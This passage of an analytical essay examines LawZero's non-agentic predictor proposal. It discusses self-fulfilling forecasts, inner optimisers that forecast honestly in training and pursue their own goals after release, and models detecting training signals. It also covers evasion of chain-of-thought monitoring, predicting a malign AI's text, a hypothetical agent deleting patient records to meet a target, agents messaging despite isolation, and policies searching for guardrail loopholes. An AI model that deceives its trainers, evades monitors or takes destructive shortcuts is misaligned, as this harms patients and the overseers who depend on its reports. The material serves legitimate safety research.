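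In the bank example with two predictors, if one claims 0.97 for the reassuring forecast and the other honestly reports 0.3, the newspaper follows the second and publishes reassurance. The first predictor's expected penalty is 0.67² + 0.21, or about 0.66, while the second's is 0.21, so the first loses by 0.45. If both claim 0.97, the newspaper publishes the warning and their scores cancel out, but either could gain 0.45 by switching to the honest answer. Making the failure more certain doesn't help, because it improves both predictors' accuracy equally.

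Hudson also proves that, among rules that treat all outcomes alike, only this kind of zero-sum competition works for every decision maker. An incentive for honesty is therefore unlikely to appear by accident, and developers would have to build it in.

The experiments used a small artificial world with eight actions and eight possible outcomes. A randomly generated neural network set the true probabilities, and a simulated decision maker had random preferences. Hudson deliberately let training take account of how each prediction affected the decision. Models trained without competition steered the decision maker towards actions that were easier to predict. They became very accurate about the chosen action but less accurate about the actions as a whole, and the decision maker's results stopped improving early. With competition, both kinds of accuracy increased and the results kept improving.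 In a second experiment, Hudson started with models that had already learned to steer. Competition between two slightly different predictions from the same model removed more of this behaviour, and removed it faster, than taking away the incentive to steer.

These results come from a toy world, and the main theorem assumes that every predictor knows the true probabilities. The options also have to be specific. If a diner asks only which restaurant to visit, the predictor still has some influence over what the diner orders there. Competition removes only the incentive that comes from scoring, so it may not restrain predictors that share an interest in the outcome for some other reason.

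If its training works as intended, LawZero's predictor should need a competitor less, because it would have no incentive to misreport any of the options.

### Who chooses between self-consistent forecasts?

When several forecasts are self-consistent, LawZero leaves the choice to the scaffold, the ordinary code around the predictor. Bengio and colleagues require the scaffold to use explicit criteria that people can audit, such as performance on fixed data, how closely a forecast matches the probability that results from publishing it, and lower predicted harm. For the first bank, 0.3 and 0.95 both match exactly, so the second criterion can't distinguish them, but the harm criterion favours 0.3. The guardrail should also block 0.95. If the chance of failure would be 0.3 with no forecast published, publishing 0.95 raises the log-odds of failure by about 3.8, far above a threshold of 0.5.

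Other reasonable criteria would lead to different outcomes. In an example from Oesterheld and colleagues, the chance of a bank run varies smoothly with the forecast, and the self-consistent forecasts are 10%, 60% and 90%. A rule that minimises harm would pick 10%. Fornasiere and colleagues suggest that the system could choose without considering consequences, for example by picking the least committal forecast. If that means the one closest to 50%, the system would publish 60%, making a run six times as likely as under the harm rule.

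Sometimes people can't agree on what counts as harm. Suppose so many voters back whichever candidate is ahead that a forecast giving either candidate a 60% chance of winning would come true. A rule for choosing between these forecasts then helps decide who wins. Bengio and colleagues accept that the scaffold can involve agency, but consider this compatible with their design because the choice is explicit and audited, not hidden inside the predictor. This is an advantage, since outsiders can read a written rule and object to it. But the people who write the rule, possibly for millions of users, still gain power over outcomes.

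Heitzig tries to remove the choice by having the oracle report a set of probabilities. The calculation starts with the chance of the event if the oracle refuses to answer. It then adds the chance of the event if the oracle announced that value, and repeats this step for every combination of the values found so far until no new ones appear. If the first bank's chance of failure is 0.3 when the oracle stays silent, announcing 0.3 doesn't change it, so the oracle reports only 0.3.

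The method works less well for a start-up whose investors will read the forecast. In Heitzig's example, forecasts of 10%, 80% and 90% for its success would all be self-consistent, and its chance without a forecast would be 40%. The oracle reports only values between 10% and 40%, because its calculation never reaches 80% or 90%. A variant of the method includes these forecasts, but its answer is the range from 10% to 90%, which tells the founder very little. Heitzig calls the choice between the two versions "a real modelling decision". The oracle has no discretion in either version, but whoever chooses between them affects what the founder and the investors hear.

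There may also be no self-consistent forecast. In an example from Hudson, an intensive care unit gives extra care to patients with a predicted risk of death above 70%. One type of patient has a 90% risk without extra care and a 20% risk with it. Any forecast up to 70% leaves the risk at 90%, and any higher forecast reduces it to 20%, so no forecast is correct after the unit acts on it.

For such cases, Bengio and colleagues say that the scaffold can pick the forecast closest to the probability that would result from issuing it. Here that would be 70%, which is 20 percentage points below the resulting risk of 90%. Any higher forecast would miss by more than 50 points. But with a forecast of 70%, the patient gets no extra care. The guardrail may not block this forecast, because withholding it could also leave the patient without extra care. Choosing the forecast with the lowest predicted harm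 would save more lives, but it would mean publishing a number that the system predicts will be badly wrong.

It would be better to give the doctors both figures, 90% without extra care and 20% with it, and let them decide. Both figures can be correct whatever the doctors do, but they still depend on accurate estimates of what would happen under the option the doctors don't choose. Once the hospital gives extra care to every patient of this type, it will stop collecting new evidence about what happens to such patients without that care.

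## Could a more capable predictor develop goals or reproduce those of dangerous agents?

LawZero wants a predictor with "no hidden goals or preferences". Training on fixed records removes the reward for steering events, but critics doubt this would be enough for a very capable system. The network might develop an internal planner with its own goals. If it models text well, it might reproduce what a dangerous AI would write. It might also infer things that its stated probabilities don't reflect.

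### Would the best predictor be an agent?

Predicting where a delivery van will be at noon is easier if you work out which route the driver would choose. A network that predicts people well therefore probably does some planning internally. This is harmless as long as the network is only working out the driver's plan. The concern is that training might produce an inner optimiser, a search or planning process inside the network that has its own objective.

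Even the objective of predicting accurately could be dangerous. An agent with the goal of predicting a camera's images perfectly could cover the lens and predict darkness from then on.

One argument holds that the best predictor would be an agent of this kind. On hard problems, a general method of pursuing accuracy works better than a collection of rules of thumb, so training favours the general method. Any predictor also has to make internal choices, such as which inputs to concentrate on and when to stop working and answer, and training shapes those choices to serve accuracy. If a system became capable enough to see that manipulating people or seizing computing power could also improve its accuracy, it might start choosing those methods too. It could work them out without having practised them in training. Supporters of this argument accept that a general predictor need not behave this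 way, but they expect it to by default.

The main objection is that developers fit predictors to past data, so training gives a network no credit for making later predictions easier. Take the bank that has a 0.3 chance of failing if depositors stay calm, and suppose part of a network starts pushing the forecast to 0.95 in order to cause a run. The forecast can't affect past records, so its expected Brier penalty on them is

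0.3 × 0.05² + 0.7 × 0.95² ≈ 0.63,

compared with 0.21 for the honest forecast. Training would weaken whatever produced the higher number.

Supporters reply that a clever planner would forecast honestly during training and wait until release to pursue its own goals, so training couldn't distinguish it from an honest predictor. But training also couldn't distinguish an honest predictor from a network that forecasts well in training and then crashes on release. A vast number of strange networks would fit the training data equally well, so a good fit is no particular reason to expect a planner.

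Critics add that training improves a network gradually, so a planner would sometimes mistake training for real use before it learned to recognise training perfectly. If it did this on 1% of the training questions and answered 0.95 to those, its average penalty would rise from 0.21 to about 0.214. The difference is small, but training would consistently act to reduce it. This is probably the best reason to expect fixed data to help. The argument would be weaker if the network had a reliable sign of training from early on, because a planner could then avoid most of these mistakes.

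In *Conditioning Predictive Models* (2023), Evan Hubinger and colleagues argued that prediction is such a simple objective that training a network to pursue it and nothing else should be easier than for any other objective they knew of. They thought pretraining was relatively unlikely to produce a deceptive agent, and hoped that tools for inspecting networks would address the remaining risk.

A predictor might need a larger network and longer training to match an agent's ability. If so, and if larger networks are more likely to contain planners, training a system to predict rather than act could lose some of its safety benefit. Nobody seems to have measured the net effect.

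### Planning inside language models

Researchers have looked for planning in language models, which are first trained only to predict text. The evidence is easy to overstate, because a probe (a small model trained to read information from a network's internal activity) can sometimes predict a model's later output even when the model isn't planning. For example, if a model always counts upwards in twos, a probe could predict the numbers it will write much later.

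Hanna and Ameisen (2026), in *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale*, set two conditions for what they call latent planning. The network must have an internal representation of a later word that causes it to write that word, and the same representation must cause it to write earlier words that fit with it. *Where's the Plan?* (2026) similarly distinguishes information that a probe can detect from information that affects the output.

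Hanna and Ameisen gave five Qwen-3 models, with 0.6 to 14 billion weights, sentences such as "Someone who handles financial records is". The right continuation is "an accountant", so the model has to anticipate the noun to choose "an" over "a". Every model chose "a" more than 80% of the time when it was correct, but only the largest did that well when the answer was "an", and the two smallest always wrote "a" instead.

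They then broke down the models' internal activity into features, each of which ideally responds to one concept, and found features for words such as "accountant". Switching these off made the models worse at choosing "an". Where a model had failed, multiplying the features' activity by five greatly improved its choices, while doing the same to random features did not.

The models planned much less over longer distances. Hanna and Ameisen gave them 985 opening lines and asked for a second line that rhymed. The larger models rhymed more than half the time, but seldom chose the earlier words to lead up to the rhyme. Jack Lindsey and colleagues had found stronger evidence of this kind of planning in Claude 3.5 Haiku in 2025. When that model had to rhyme with "grab it", a representation of "rabbit" influenced both the last word and the words before it.

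Planning can arise in a language model without anyone designing it, and larger models plan better. But the plans found so far are short and concern only the model's own text. Preparing for the word "accountant" is not a preference about anything outside the sentence. The Qwen models had also been trained further to follow instructions, so pretraining may not explain all of their planning. LawZero's predictor has less use for this kind of planning because it returns a number, but LawZero's Explainer proposes whole statements and might benefit from it.

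### Can a network tell training from use?

A planner that behaves well only during training needs some way to recognise training. The wording of a question could reveal this, but in *Language models recognize dropout and Gaussian noise applied to their activations*, a LawZero study of eight open models with 8 to 36 billion weights, Fornasiere, Bronzi and colleagues (2026) looked for a sign that doesn't depend on the wording. Dropout sets some of a network's internal values to zero at random, and some developers use it during training but not afterwards. Gaussian noise adds small random numbers to those values, and developers sometimes use it while people are using a model.

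The researchers showed each model two sentences, disturbed its internal activity while it processed one of them, and asked it which one. With enough disturbance, every model was right about 80% of the time or more, and most reached 100%. The models could still answer ordinary questions about either sentence, so the disturbance wasn't simply drawing them towards one of the two. Olmo 3.1, whose developers publish versions from different stages of training, already did better than chance after pretraining.

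Naming the type of disturbance was much harder. Two Qwen models became more accurate as the disturbance grew stronger. One of them correctly identified noise up to 86.7% of the time when the labels were "masking" and "jitter". Fifty pairs of unrelated labels, such as "X" and "Y", produced no similar pattern, so the models seem to have connected the disturbance to the meaning of the words.

According to their documentation, none of the eight models had been trained with either disturbance. The study therefore shows that models can detect a possible sign of training, but not that any model changes its behaviour in response. Developers can also remove this sign by running the network in exactly the same way during training and use. Other signs are harder to remove. For example, if a question mentions an event later than anything in the training data, training has probably ended.

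Researchers have seen models reason about their own training, though the cases involve reinforcement learning. OpenAI reports that an internal model sometimes considered how its actions might shape future models and, in some cases, how training might favour one forecast over another. Fornasiere and colleagues also quote Anthropic's report that its recent models "can distinguish the training and deployment distributions". A predictor trained on fixed records would have less reason to learn to think about its training, because nothing it did would earn a reward. However, an inner optimiser that had arisen for some other reason would still benefit from recognising when it was being trained.

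### How LawZero answers the worry about inner optimisers

Bengio and colleagues rely on the argument behind their safety theorem, that the coordinated pattern of errors needed for serious harm is extremely rare, whatever causes it. They do not claim that training can never produce an inner optimiser. They compare reliably causing a difficult outcome to finding a needle in a haystack. The search needs a signal that it is getting closer, which their training process does not provide.

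This answer works better for ordinary mistakes than for inner optimisers, because a single inner optimiser could coordinate thousands of errors. Bengio and colleagues also describe such coordinated errors as high-loss behaviour, which should help training remove them. This holds if the loss covers the questions the network gets wrong. But training can sample only some of the questions people might ask, and an inner optimiser that answered those honestly would not increase the measured loss.

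The predictor keeps no memory between questions, so to misbehave selectively it would have to recognise the questions that matter from their content or from its own internal activity. This makes a long-running plan harder but doesn't rule one out, because the same network can apply the same policy whenever a certain kind of question appears.

### A predictor that knows about itself

The 2025 proposal described Scientist AI as having no awareness of its own circumstances (situational awareness). Critics replied that a powerful system that forms hypotheses about the world will probably form some about itself. They also argued that a mismatch between the system's model of the world and reality could have the same effect as a lasting goal, even if the system had no hidden aims and its predictions were never wrong.

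For example, suppose a predictor forms the hypothesis that electricity companies will let systems like itself run their grids. If the companies treat its forecasts as expert advice and hand over control, the hypothesis comes true. If the same thing happened in many other industries, the predictor would look much like an agent gathering power.

LawZero accepts the first part of this objection in its 2026 design, since a predictor that forecasts the effects of its own answers has to include itself in its model of the world. LawZero now claims that the predictor has no preference among the outcomes it predicts. The guardrail could block a forecast like the one about electricity grids only if its designers had thought to specify that harm.

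Self-knowledge is also a risk, because if training did produce an inner optimiser, the optimiser could use that knowledge to work out when its answers would affect the world.

### Predicting what a dangerous AI would write

A predictor with no goals could still produce dangerous text by accurately predicting what an author with goals would write. Hubinger and colleagues called it "highly unsafe" to ask a predictor to predict itself or another AI, since the AI it predicts may be dangerous. They compared this to trusting a person who was doing their best to imitate a malign superintelligence.

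The problem could arise even if nobody asked about AI. A language model treats a prompt as part of a document and predicts the rest. When Hubinger and colleagues gave GPT-3.5 the title "A full solution to the AI alignment problem", it wrote that no single solution exists. When they presented the document as a technical report from ARC, an alignment research group, it appeared to attempt one. Users who want better work therefore have a reason to attribute the document to a more capable author. But if the work they describe is far beyond what people can currently do, the most likely author may be an AI.

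Suppose a model assigns a one in a million chance to human researchers publishing a complete solution this year, and a one in 10,000 chance to a hidden superintelligence publishing something that looks like one. If a user's prompt implies that such a document exists, the model should assign about a 99% probability to the superintelligence having written it. An accurate continuation could then contain whatever the superintelligence would write to deceive its readers.

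Asking for a document from the future makes human progress more plausible, but the future may also contain more powerful AI. Hubinger and colleagues mainly proposed asking for the work of human experts in a world without advanced AI. They also suggested labelling training documents with their dates and web addresses, so that users could specify a trustworthy source. LawZero's contextualised records would include similar details, though mainly to help the system judge whether claims are true.

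Later research tested whether what people write about AI affects how language models behave. In *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) trained models with 6.9 billion weights from scratch, varying the text about AI in the training data. One version left out most discussion of AI. Two others kept the ordinary text and added synthetic documents, making up about 1% of the training data, in which AI systems behaved badly in one version and well in the other.

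They then told each model that it was an AI assistant and gave it 4,174 scenarios, each with two possible actions. The misaligned action would help the AI avoid shutdown, gain resources or achieve something similar. The synthetic documents covered situations like those in 2,671 of the scenarios but not the other 1,503. Before any further training, the models chose the misaligned action at the following rates.

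| Training text | Scenarios like those in the added documents | Other scenarios |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary text | 45% | 40% |
| Most discussion of AI removed | 31% | 22% |
| Documents about badly behaved AI added | 51% | 40% |
| Documents about well-behaved AI added | 9% | 6% |

A model choosing at random would score 50%, so the model trained on ordinary text did not strongly favour misaligned actions. Adding stories of bad behaviour made little difference, and none in the other scenarios. The evidence that ordinary writing about AI does harm comes mainly from the filtered model, but the filter also removed neutral discussion of AI. Documents about good behaviour had by far the largest effect, which extended to scenarios they did not cover.

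The effect persisted after Tice and colleagues gave all the models the same further training in following instructions and behaving safely. When prompted to be helpful, honest and harmless, the model trained on text about well-behaved AI chose the misaligned action 9% of the time, compared with 34% for the model trained on ordinary text. The model trained on extra stories about bad behaviour also ended up less misaligned than the one trained on ordinary text, so such stories do not always make a model more misaligned.

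These results support the idea that a language model predicts how an AI assistant would behave partly from what people have written about AI. They apply only partly to Scientist AI. LawZero's system would treat a story about a treacherous AI as a record that somebody wrote such a story. If a user asked whether releasing an answer would cause harm, the predictor would use the story as evidence about its author rather than continue the plot. The story shouldn't affect the predictor's answer unless it also contained real evidence about AI.

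Someone could still ask the predictor which words a dangerous AI would most likely write next. Bengio and colleagues see no problem in predicting agents honestly, because the predictor doesn't choose the words to achieve a goal. That describes the predictor fairly, but it doesn't make the predicted words safe to read or carry out. Protection has to come from the guardrail and from whoever decides which questions to allow.

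The posterior itself could also give weight to a hidden agent, for instance one that had tampered with the data. Bengio and colleagues answer this possibility with the same argument about rare patterns of error. But that argument concerns departures from the posterior, and they assume that the exact posterior is safe with the guardrail in place.

### Knowledge that the answers leave out

In their work on eliciting latent knowledge, Paul Christiano and colleagues used the example of a diamond in a vault, watched by a camera. Suppose developers train a network to predict the camera's images. A thief takes the diamond and covers the lens with a screen that shows the diamond still in place. The network may correctly represent the theft internally, but it will predict an image of the diamond, because that is what the camera will show.

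Asking the network whether the diamond is still there doesn't necessarily help, because it could learn to report what a person watching the camera would believe. Those reports match the truth in every training example that people labelled correctly, so training may not correct the network. Hubinger and colleagues tried to avoid the problem by asking only for predictions of things somebody could observe. LawZero can't do this, because it wants direct answers about whether claims are true.

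Small gaps of this kind already exist in language models. Hanna and Ameisen found that the smaller Qwen models could work out that one dog was left but still wrote "there are 1 dog". In LawZero's study, Olmo 3.1 could identify which of two sentences the researchers had disturbed, but when shown a single sentence and asked whether they had disturbed it, it rarely answered "yes". Training on preferred answers had made it more reluctant to say "yes" when uncertain, without making it less sensitive to the disturbance. The training also made it answer "no" more often to other questions without a clear answer, so this looks like general caution rather than an attempt to hide something.

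More capable models can also do more of their reasoning without writing it down. This matters because developers often check a model by reading the steps it writes before it answers. OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) compares how well models reason without written steps and how well they control what their written reasoning reveals. Models that predicted text better after pretraining, as measured by perplexity, were also better at reasoning without written steps. Some changes to the network's design also improved unwritten reasoning. Reinforcement learning and training on text from other models could increase control over what the written steps revealed.

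OpenAI's researchers call these two abilities imperfect proxies for how easily people can monitor a model, but they expect monitoring through written reasoning to become harder as models improve. draganover (2026) collected further evidence in *Hillclimbing perplexity is bad for chain-of-thought monitorability* and reported a strong correlation between lower perplexity and unwritten reasoning. The correlation can't show whether unwritten reasoning comes from better prediction itself or from the larger networks and datasets that usually produce it. This distinction hardly matters for LawZero, since a very capable predictor would probably need a large network and dataset anyway.

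Of the evidence about language models, this seems the most likely to apply to LawZero's predictor, because it links unwritten reasoning to better prediction and doesn't depend on reward. It shows that a network can do more work internally, but it doesn't show any intent to conceal. Even so, as the predictor improves, its direct answers may depend less on the statements that the Explainer proposes. People could then read a sensible explanation that had little to do with how the network reached its answer.

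Bengio and colleagues reply that the Explainer's statements are part of the calculation and that training penalises inconsistent probabilities, so a plausible explanation that didn't support its conclusion should increase the loss.

That catches contradictions between the stated probabilities, but it can't directly catch a difference between those probabilities and what the network represents internally. In the vault example, suppose the predictor gives a 99% chance that the camera shows the real scene. It gives the diamond a 99% chance of being there if so, and a 50% chance if not. The average is

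0.99 × 0.99 + 0.01 × 0.5 ≈ 98.5%.

If the direct answer is also 98.5%, the numbers are consistent, but they would still be misleading if another part of the network represented the screen in front of the lens. Other records, such as an alarm or a later insurance claim, can help because they would be hard to explain if the camera were working. This protection is weakest on questions with few such records, including many about the future.

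Bengio and colleagues acknowledge that eliciting latent knowledge "is not fully resolved". Some internal representations may have no equivalent in words, so the Explainer could not state them. They say the remaining concern is an inner optimiser that gives generally coherent explanations while steering the answers that matter for safety. They argue that a dangerous optimiser would have to reveal itself in its explanations or produce the coordinated errors that their theorem treats as rare. Their protection against hidden knowledge therefore depends on the same unmeasured quantities as the rest of their safety argument.

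Researchers could study the problem in small artificial worlds where they control both the sensors and what actually happens. They could train a predictor on records that include some tampering, then compare its stated probabilities with what they can read from its internal activity. They would also need to alter that activity and check whether the predictor's answers change, because a probe can detect information that the network never uses.

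Such a test would work best with a predictor trained from scratch. A language model fine-tuned with LawZero's method might keep the planning habits and learned characters of the original model. If it became more honest, that would be evidence in favour of the training method, but it wouldn't show whether a predictor trained from scratch would develop its own goals.

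## Does a predictor stay safe when it is built into a larger system?

A predictor without goals can still make the judgements that a system with goals acts on. People can build such an agent on top of a predictor with very little code, but Bengio and colleagues' safety theorem covers only a single predictor behind its guardrail.

### Turning predictions into actions

Suppose a hospital wants its waiting list below 100 patients by the end of the month, and its managers connect a predictor to a short program. The program starts with a list of possible actions. For each one, it queries the predictor for the probability that the hospital will meet its target if it takes that action. It then carries out the action with the highest probability, adds the result to the context and starts again. At every step, it picks the action a with the largest value of

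Q(target met | situation, do(a)).

The "do" again marks an intervention. Hospitals that open weekend clinics tend to have long waiting lists already, so an ordinary conditional probability might link a new clinic to longer waits.

Suppose the predictor gives these answers about three actions. The last column assumes that meeting the target and harming a patient are independent.

| Action | Meets the target | Seriously harms a patient | Meets the target without serious harm |
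|---|---|---|---|
| Open a weekend clinic | 55% | 2% | 53.9% |
| Pay another hospital to treat some patients | 70% | 3% | 67.9% |
| Delete the records of the patients who have waited longest | 98% | 25% | 73.5% |

If the program queries the predictor only about the target, the program deletes the records. The predictor has no goal of harming anyone and all its answers could be right, but the deletion causes harm because the program's queries left out the patients.

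Asking the predictor about harm as well as the user's goal may not be enough to keep the system safe. Bengio told 80,000 Hours that people could ask how likely an action is to achieve both the user's goal and a safety goal. With these numbers, deleting the records still scores highest, because its high chance of meeting the target outweighs the 25% risk to patients.

A separate veto works better here. Suppose the risk of serious harm is 2% if the hospital carries on as usual. Deleting the records raises the log-odds of harm by 2.8, while paying another hospital raises them by 0.4. A guardrail that blocks any action raising the log-odds by more than 0.5 would stop the deletion and allow the payment. But if the designers had defined harm as a death within the month, the guardrail might have allowed the deletion, because its victims would mostly suffer later.

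The program also supplies what the predictor lacks. LawZero's predictor has no memory between questions, but the program's record of past actions serves as one. The program can change hospital records, and it keeps choosing actions that bring the target closer. The combination is therefore an agent. Bengio and colleagues accept that a system can be agentic even if its predictor is not.

Real problems have too many possible plans to list. Ten choices at each of ten steps already give ten billion plans, so someone or something has to propose the promising ones. People keep much of the control if they do this themselves, but if a network trained by reinforcement learning does it, the system contains an ordinary agent and the predictor only filters the plans it proposes.

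### Is the line between predictor and agent real?

When Holden Karnofsky proposed tool AI in 2012, he sketched a program much like the hospital's. It went through every possible action, predicted each outcome, scored it against what the user wanted and kept the best action. Its last step was to report that action to the user. If a programmer changed that step to carrying out the action, the tool would become an agent. An online comment, *What exactly is the difference between a “tool” and an “agent”*, similarly asks what separates a tool ordered to reach a goal from an agent programmed with that goal.

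The dispute returned in 2025, when Bengio and colleagues contrasted a chess-playing AI, which prefers winning to losing, with a classifier that has no such preference. One critic replied that developers could easily train an AI to classify chess moves by quality, and that people could then turn it into a player by calling its outputs "moves" instead of "classifications", without changing the network. A language model also "merely" predicts the next token, so the critic thought it meant little that a system could be described as non-agentic.

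A description can also make a system sound more dangerous than it is. *Holden Karnofsky's Singularity Institute Objection 2* records that Karnofsky had acknowledged one could fit a utility function to the behaviour of Google Maps, but being able to do so doesn't make Google Maps dangerous.

A defender of the proposal answered that the danger grows with how strongly training selects a system's outputs for their results, how long a period developers measure those results over, and how much of the world lies between the output and the result. The most dangerous extreme is a system trained on a company's share price that takes many actions a second for years. Today's language-model agents are well below that, because they train on shorter tasks with less connection to the outside world. A predictor trained on fixed records is at the bottom. The defender accepted that scaffolding might turn such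 a predictor into an agent, but thought it important that people could choose not to add it. The critic agreed that there was a spectrum and called the direction promising, but expected the proposed protections to fail at superhuman capability.

One way to make the distinction concrete is to change how people respond to a system's outputs. Suppose the owner of a chess program starts playing whichever move it ranks lowest. If training rewarded the program for winning this owner's games, it would learn to rank the best moves lowest. A classifier trained on a fixed set of graded moves would keep ranking the best moves highest, and its owner would lose.

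The difference between the components is real, but it can disappear when someone connects them to other things. If ordinary code always plays the classifier's top-ranked move, the combined system tries to win just as a purpose-built chess player does.

The chess classifier's grades assume that the aim is to win. LawZero's predictor has an advantage because it could estimate the chance of winning, of drawing or of losing quickly, and whoever wrote the question would choose the goal. People could read that goal in the code and change it, and the predictor would have no reason to resist. This is much better than having a goal hidden among billions of weights, but people could still write a bad goal.

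### When people carry out the plan

Karnofsky wanted a person to decide whether to act on the system's plans. Eliezer Yudkowsky replied that "just make suggestions" seems safer when stated in English than when written as a working program, because the programmers have to specify how the system chooses what to show. If it chooses according to the effect on the reader, showing a plan is itself a way of acting on the world. Yudkowsky called such outputs "explanation-actions".

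He repeated a reader's example in which someone asks a system for the cheapest way to get rid of a disease. The system answers that the patient will die soon and that nothing can prevent it. In despair, the patient ends their own life, which makes the forecast correct and gets rid of the disease at no cost.

LawZero's predictor would not choose its answer in this way, but a program that uses it to search for plans might. Suppose an honest plan has an 80% chance of working if people follow it, but it mentions an unpleasant side effect, so they follow it only half the time and its overall chance of success is 40%. Another plan hides the side effect. It has only a 60% chance of working if followed, but people would follow it 90% of the time, so its overall chance is 54%. A program that ranks plans by their overall chance of success would choose the misleading one. A safer program would rank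 plans by how well they would work if people followed them, and leave people to decide whether to follow them.

A human check also adds less safety when the plan is hard to understand. Yudkowsky pointed out that a chess computer's full reason for moving a pawn may be a search through billions of positions. Likewise, if a system proposed a DNA sequence for a protein that cures cancer, people might be unable to confirm for themselves how the protein would fold. He admitted that he had made little progress in working out exactly how much safety a person's approval adds.

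*Some Thoughts on Bengio's Scientist AI* raises a related worry. If somebody asked a predictor how to cure cancer, the answer could be a plan that includes building an AI agent to do it. The plan might work, but anyone who followed it would then have an agent to which the predictor's safety argument doesn't apply.

The designers could count the creation of such an agent as a harm and have the guardrail check for it. This check would catch a plan that explicitly includes training an agent, but it is less certain to catch a plan to give a research company more money and computing power, which might lead to the same result.

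### Could many narrow services replace one agent?

Eric Drexler's 2019 report *Reframing Superintelligence* proposed another way to avoid a single powerful agent. It described "comprehensive AI services", a large collection of systems that each do a limited job with limited time and resources. Some would develop new services, so AI could keep improving without an agent that rewrites itself. Drexler argued that the collection could be extremely capable without behaving like one agent with one goal, though some of the services could be agents.

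In drug research, for example, one service could propose molecules, another could predict whether they are toxic, and a third could plan laboratory tests. The toxicity service doesn't need a preference about whether the drug reaches the market. LawZero's predictor would fit easily into this arrangement, and people could replace one part without rebuilding the rest.

However, limits on each part don't necessarily limit what the parts do together. Suppose an online shop uses one service to write advertisements, another to predict who will click on them and a third to move money towards the advertisements that sell most. After many rounds, the feedback from sales may lead the shop to spend most of its budget on advertisements that exploit lonely or anxious people. This can happen without anyone asking for it or any of the services representing it as a goal.

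Drexler's approach therefore helps most when there are few connections between services and people decide what happens at each one. If a company automates all the connections and keeps whatever improves its results, it may recreate the kind of selection that made agents worrying.

### How acceptable risks add up

A predictor can contribute to a disaster even if nobody turns it into an agent. The guardrail in the 2026 paper checks one answer at a time, so the total risk across many answers can become very large even if each one passes.

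Suppose the probability of some disaster is 1%, which is −4.6 in log-odds, and each answer adds 0.05. With a threshold of 0.5, every answer passes easily. The first one raises the probability only from 1% to 1.05%. If the effects add, 100 answers raise the log-odds by 5, to about 0.4, and

1 / (1 + e^−0.4) ≈ 0.60.

The probability of disaster is now about 60%. It would have been about 11% after 50 answers.

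Giving the guardrail a record of earlier answers doesn't solve this. Before the hundredth answer, the probability is already about 59%, and releasing that answer would raise it to 60%. The guardrail compares these two probabilities and allows the answer because the increase is still only 0.05 in log-odds.

The effects may not simply add. Telling someone the same thing a second time may have almost no additional effect. Two answers can also be harmless alone but dangerous together, such as the two halves of a recipe for a poison. With a record of earlier answers, the guardrail could detect the large jump in risk when somebody requests the second half, but not if two people each asked for one half and the system kept their histories separate.

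Bengio and colleagues therefore need the separate condition that the exact posterior, with its guardrail, stays within A_safe, the designers' limit on total added risk. They state that checking each answer does not establish this condition, and that developers must verify or assume it for each harm and each way of using the system.

A risk budget is one way to meet the condition. If the designers know that the combined effect of the answers is at most the sum of their individual effects, they can keep the total increase over 100 answers to 0.5 by allowing 0.005 for each. In the example, the final probability of disaster would then be at most about 1.6%. The paper also mentions budgets that the system updates, thresholds that change over time and limits that reset after each episode, but leaves these to future work.

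Budgets become hard to use when a system gives many answers. Split equally among a million answers, the same budget would allow 0.0000005 for each. No existing model is anywhere near that accurate. In Potash's tests, even the most accurate model's direct answers were wrong by an average of 0.34 in log-odds. Some of the error might cancel out, because the guardrail compares two estimates from the same network, but almost all of it would have to. Most answers probably add no risk, so a budget that counts only the risky ones could last longer. The system would still need a reliable way to identify risky answers, and it would have to stop giving them once the budget ran out.

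### What changes when several predictors interact?

Bengio and colleagues state their guarantee for one predictor and leave open whether it holds for several that interact. One difficulty is that each predictor can stay within its budget while their combined effect exceeds it. For example, three newspapers, each with its own predictor and guardrail, might be about to publish warnings about the same bank. Each warning would raise the log-odds of the bank's failure by 0.4, below the threshold of 0.5. If all three publish and the effects add, the log-odds rise by 1.2, which would raise a 5% chance of failure to about 15%.

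More accurate predictors would not fix this. Each predictor could correctly forecast that the other two warnings will appear and still calculate that its own warning adds only 0.4. Somebody would have to set a limit for all three newspapers together.

Predictors could also make one another overconfident. Suppose two predictors have the same evidence about a rumour, and that evidence supports a 60% probability that the rumour is true, or odds of 1.5 to 1. One publishes that figure. If the other treats it as new evidence, it multiplies its own odds by 1.5 and publishes 69%. If the first then treats that answer as new evidence too, it will reach 77%, although the underlying evidence hasn't changed. LawZero's contextualised records should reduce this problem by marking each forecast as a particular system's claim. The predictors would still have to work out which forecasts drew on the same evidence.

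Using several predictors to check one another can make a system safer, but copies of the same network add little protection. If three independent checkers each miss 1% of dangerous plans, about one dangerous plan in a million will get past all three. Three identical copies that receive the same question will all miss the same 1%. Drexler argued that developers could prevent AI systems from colluding by giving them different designs, information and tasks. LawZero's predictors should have no reason to collude, but these differences would make them less likely to share a mistake.

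Developers may not know which systems are interacting. The agents in OpenAI's July 2026 incident left one another messages although the company had meant to isolate them. Those agents were trained on reward, so their behaviour is poor evidence of how predictors would behave, but developers could fail to isolate any kind of AI in the same way. People can also misuse several models together by splitting a harmful task into parts that each look harmless.

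### LawZero's plan to build an agent

LawZero intends to build more than a predictor. In his April 2025 talk, Bengio suggested that non-agentic AI might be a path towards safe agents. In an 80,000 Hours interview recorded on 16 April 2026, he said he could have communicated this better, because he had concentrated on predictors while companies wanted agents. Wiblin, who interviewed him, summarised his newer view as the claim that an honest predictor can become a capable agent without losing its "safety guarantees".

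In LawZero's plan, as in the hospital program, the predictor estimates how likely an action is to achieve the user's goal safely, and those estimates determine the policy, the rule for choosing actions. LawZero would then train the policy and the guardrail together.

Bengio's reason is that a separately trained policy could learn to exploit the guardrail's mistakes. Suppose the guardrail wrongly allows one harmful action in 1,000, and its mistakes are independent. Somebody who proposes a single harmful action has a 0.1% chance of getting it through. A policy that tries 1,000 of them has a

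1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 63%

chance of finding at least one that passes. If harmful shortcuts are also the quickest way to reach the goal, the policy will tend to choose it.

The paper's accuracy argument is weaker when a policy chooses the questions. Even if confident mistakes are very rare on ordinary questions, a policy can find them by searching and then act on them, so a guardrail that is accurate on average may still fail often.

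Bengio considers it hopeless to defend an imperfect guardrail against a fully adversarial policy. LawZero would avoid this problem by using one network as both policy and guardrail, asking it which action to take and what harm the action might cause. Training would restrain the policy in situations where the guardrail was uncertain. The network would also estimate how reliable each of its answers was, and the system could reject an action if the estimate of harm was unreliable.

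This should help with mistakes where the network is uncertain. It helps less with confident mistakes, and sharing a network might make some of those worse. For example, if the network hasn't learned that deleting a patient's record delays treatment, it could rate the deletion as both effective and safe, whereas a separate guardrail might have learned about the delay. LawZero would therefore have to show that training the two together removes more loopholes than it creates shared blind spots.

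### How much of the guarantee would survive?

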